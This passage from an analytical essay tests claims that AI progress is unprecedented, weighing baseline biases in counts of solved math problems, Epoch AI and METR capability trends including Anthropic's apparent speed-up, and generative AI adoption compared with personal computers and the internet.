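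Without a ranking, anyone could inflate such a count by including trivial problems. Binder contrasts the Riemann hypothesis with ten obscure problems that OpenAI said in October 2025 had been solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed them, and he left behind more than a thousand questions, many of which hardly anyone had studied.

But ranking problems by mentions probably leaves out some that mathematicians solved long ago. Suppose every problem attracts 100 papers a year until somebody solves it. A problem solved at the end of 1995 would have 400 mentions since 1992, while one that stayed open until the end of 2026 would have 3,500. Papers still mention a result after it is proved, but often under a new name. Catalan's conjecture, for example, became Mihăilescu's theorem after Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. Mathematicians also publish more papers each year than they used to, which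 favours problems that were still open recently. And if the ranking includes papers about the new solutions, those papers will have moved some problems up the list.

All of these faults make the past look slower than it was, but they may be too small to matter. The period from 1992 to 2025 had at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. The table shows how the comparison would change if the list had missed some of these earlier solutions. It treats the 32 later solutions as a full year's total, although they took only six months.

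| Share of earlier solutions missing | Most solutions a year, 1992–2025 | How many times faster 2026 was |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 35 |
| Half | 1.8 | 18 |
| Nine in ten | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| 97% | 30 | About the same |

If any past year matched 2026's total of 32 solutions, the list must have missed at least 28 of that year's solutions, or 88%.

Each problem added to a list of 100 must also replace one already there. If 50 problems with forgotten solutions from before 2026 replaced 50 of the listed problems at random, about 16 of the recent solutions would remain. The earlier period would then have at most 66 solutions, or just under two a year, and the rate in 2026 would still be about eight times as high.

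The bias also gets weaker towards the present. In the example above, a problem solved in 2020 would have had 29 years of mentions, compared with 35 for one solved in 2026, so its score would be only about a sixth lower. If the ranking were leaving out many problems solved in the past, we would expect the count to rise in the years just before 2026, when it would leave out the fewest, but none of those years had more than four.

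Dating errors can have a similar effect. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Anyone who dated the solutions by these changes would count older work as recent. This mistake is easy to make with an obscure problem, but hardly possible with one of the 100 that mathematicians mention most.

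Some of the recent proofs may also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs (less than 1%) and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. Even if a tenth of Binder's 32 solutions failed, about 29 would remain.

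The recent results aren't of an unusually easy kind, either. Binder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples can be easier to produce than other results because one is enough to disprove a conjecture, and a computer might find it by searching.

AI companies have good reason to work on famous problems, so the top 100 may be getting solved faster than other problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced a result on 372. It fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of the problems it attempted. Nobody can calculate this success rate for human mathematicians, because they rarely publish their failures. The counts show that solutions are arriving much faster, but not whether AI succeeds more often per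 attempt than human mathematicians do.

A different ranking gives a similar result. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models judge which of two problems is more important, so a problem's rank doesn't depend directly on how many papers mention it. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems among the results that OpenAI released on a single day. The list can't supply a baseline, though, because it includes only problems that were open when ProofAtlas compiled it and so leaves out comparable problems that people solved in the 1990s.

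Binder writes that the event has no precedent in the history of science, but a count starting in 1992 can't show that. To extend the comparison further back, a historian would need lists of problems that mathematicians drew up before the solutions came. The best known, David Hilbert's list of 1900, has only 23 problems, and mathematicians spent much of the following century on them. Even solving all 23 in six months would have meant fewer solutions than 32. The two lists aren't equivalent, but it is hard to think of any earlier half-year that matches this one.

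### Few models before 2024

The record of what AI models can do is much shorter. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, into one score. Globaia, a website that charts the scores, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

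Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models of the older kind gained only 6 points a year.

The 6-point figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It is the only record-holder in the series until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. GPT-4's score is 126, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 121 to 130. The last record-holder of the older kind was GPT-4.5, which scored 138 in February 2025. The average gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was 5.8 points a year.

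| GPT-4's true score | Gain a year, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | How many times faster 14 points a year is |
|---|---|---|
| 121 (bottom of the interval) | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 126 (best estimate) | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 130 (top of the interval) | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The acceleration would disappear only if GPT-4 had scored about 110. That is 3 points below Epoch AI's score for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model GPT-4 replaced. The uncertainty about GPT-4's score therefore affects the size of the acceleration but can't eliminate it.

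The baseline's start date is a more serious problem. GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, so a series that begins with it leaves out that advance but includes the year of slow progress that followed. If the GPT-3.5 of March 2022 was about as good as the version from June 2023, the best score rose by 13 points in the year before GPT-4, almost as fast as it has risen since 2024. To extend its data back to March 2022, Epoch AI had to add a GPT-3.5 score from one of its earlier analyses. Its other estimate of the old pace, 8 points a year instead of 6, may be higher because it includes models from before GPT-4.

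Epoch AI also scored the early models retrospectively. GPT-4's present score must have been calculated at least 29 months after the model's release, because GPT-5, which fixes one end of the scale, came out in August 2025. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. If GPT-4's score alone changed by 3 points, the older rate would change by about 1.5 points a year, which is a quarter of that rate.

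AlexNet is an earlier example of an AI advance with a short baseline. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs, and persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind today's AI. Programs could make five guesses for each photograph. The winning entry got all five wrong for 28.2% of photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the share fell to 16.4% with AlexNet. If errors had kept falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, as they did from 2010 to 2011, they would have reached AlexNet's level only about three years later, so AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more. But on that trend, even a program that made no mistakes would have been less than ten years ahead. The contest had begun only in 2010, so its record was too short to show how unusual AlexNet was.

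Computer chess has a longer record, but it also starts late. AI Impacts found smooth progress in ratings from a Swedish association that go back to 1984, about thirty years after people began writing chess programs. The ratings don't cover those early programs, which may have improved just as smoothly.

The most recent scores on Epoch AI's index don't amount to a jump in AI Impacts' sense, which requires being ten years ahead of the trend. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record and 11.5 points more than its predecessor from June. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months instead of five, so the model was five months ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to score 140 points above the trend, almost three times the rise since GPT-4.

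The claim that AI is unusually fast is therefore about its pace, which is hard to estimate from a few months of scores. The predecessor's score has a confidence interval of 159 to 166, so even if 174 is exactly right, models could have been improving at anything from 20 to 35 points a year since June.

### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

The strongest recent claim about pace concerns a single company and comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and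 October 2025.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every company's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR allows for more uncertainty than the confidence interval shows, and says a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

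A rough check with Epoch AI's scores gives similar results. The table below compares the average yearly gain up to autumn 2025 with the gain from then until Claude Fable 5.2. The dividing point is Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 Pro for all companies together.

| Models counted | First model in the baseline | Earlier gain a year | Later gain a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Claude 2, July 2023 | 12.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 |
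| Anthropic's | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| All companies' | GPT-4, March 2023 | 9.4 | 21.8 | 2.3 |
| All companies' | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| All companies' | o1-mini, September 2024 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 1.7 |

None of the ratios is close to 1, so the acceleration doesn't depend on one choice of baseline. The starting date hardly matters for Anthropic alone, but moving it by less than a year changes the ratio for the whole field from 2.3 to 1.5, because the earlier date includes the quiet year after GPT-4.

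Anthropic's acceleration may also not be new to the field. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount. Anthropic may have started to benefit later from the same kind of training. In that case, METR's baseline covers the months when Anthropic lagged, and part of the doubling repeats what OpenAI had already done.

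That would help explain why METR's figure for all companies is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. But a company that was only catching up would stop gaining when it reached the leaders, and Anthropic has set new records since. The evidence fits a mixture of catching up and real acceleration, and doesn't show how much of each.

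METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the cause is instead a training method that arrived late, the speed-up is less likely to keep growing.

Records of the present are incomplete too. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, and may never release some. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this gap in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself. He accepts that the public models alone could mean Anthropic made one step up with its powerful Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

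Unreleased models can also exaggerate an acceleration if researchers include them only for recent years. Suppose a company's models improve by 12 points every year, and its best private model is always 4 points better than its best public one. A researcher who compares the best public model at the start of last year with the best private model at the end would measure a gain of 16 points. Progress would seem to have sped up by a third, although its rate stayed the same.

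dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A version with a jump at Mythos also needed a faster pace afterwards, about 1.6 times the earlier one. When dprkay assumed that Mythos took ten weeks to start speeding up research, the figure was 1.7. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. But the error bars are so large that dprkay doesn't rule out a single straight line.

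Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so we can't assume the full record would make the case stronger.

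Measuring the newest models is also difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving but also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's scores show a similar problem for both earlier and newer models. The confidence interval is about 9 points wide for GPT-4 and 6 for Claude Fable 5, but only 3 for o1, which came between them.

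METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, avoids an arbitrary scale. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. An update with longer tasks and more models later confirmed that progress had sped up.

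However, the same multiple on this scale is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up that METR first noticed may come from the scale. Models have since kept improving quickly on longer tasks, which the easy stretch can't explain.

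The index, METR's assessment and the time horizons make a good case that AI models are improving faster than they did in 2023. They offer little evidence on whether AI ever improved this fast before 2022, because nobody has put the earlier systems on the same scale. The year before GPT-4 may already have come close to the pace of 2025. The past year's 22 points would clearly exceed that earlier pace, but the record covers only about five years.

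### Adoption of AI, computers and the internet

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known comparison of adoption in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August 2024, 21 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that about 39% used generative AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 20% of people used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about 20% used the internet in 1997, two years after it fully opened to commercial traffic. When Bick and his colleagues repeated their survey in August 2025, more than half of respondents used generative AI.

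The Census Bureau first asked about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 1997, so its surveys don't cover the years just after each launch. This gap has little effect on the comparison with AI. The number of computer users was growing, so it can't have been higher in 1983 than in 1984. Personal computers could have spread as fast as AI only if the 1984 survey missed about half of all users.

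The starting year is easier to dispute. Apple and others had been selling personal computers to ordinary people since 1977, before IBM's machine came out. Many people first saw the web through the Mosaic browser of 1993. Generative AI was also available before ChatGPT, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020.

| Technology | Points a year from the mass-market launch | Points a year from the earlier start |
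|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 7 (from 1981) | 3 (from 1977) |
| Internet | 10 (from 1995) | 5 (from 1993) |
| Generative AI | 22 (from November 2022) | 9 (from June 2020) |

AI comes first in both columns. The size of its lead depends on the starting year, but it stays first as long as the same rule sets the starting year for each technology. Counting the internet from 1995 and AI from 2020 would make the internet look slightly faster, but that would compare the internet's mass-market launch with AI's release to developers.

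The surveys also differed in method. In the Census Bureau's interviews, one adult often answered for a whole household and might not have known who used a computer at work. Bick and his colleagues modelled their questions on the Census Bureau's but asked them online, so they could reach only internet users. If one adult in ten was offline and none of those used AI, the 39% would fall to 35%, still well above 20%.

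AI's lead is much smaller at work. About 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024, compared with about 25% who used a computer at work in 1984. If the 1984 survey missed one in nine workers who used a computer on the job, the two shares were about equal. AI reached that level sooner after its launch, but Bick and his colleagues conclude only that it spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer.

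Even a perfect survey would not make the adoption of AI directly comparable with that of personal computers. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500, while anybody with a phone or a laptop could try ChatGPT for free. AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet had already spread. To call its adoption unprecedented, researchers would also have to compare it with radio, television and smartphones, and above all with other free online services, such as search engines and social networks.
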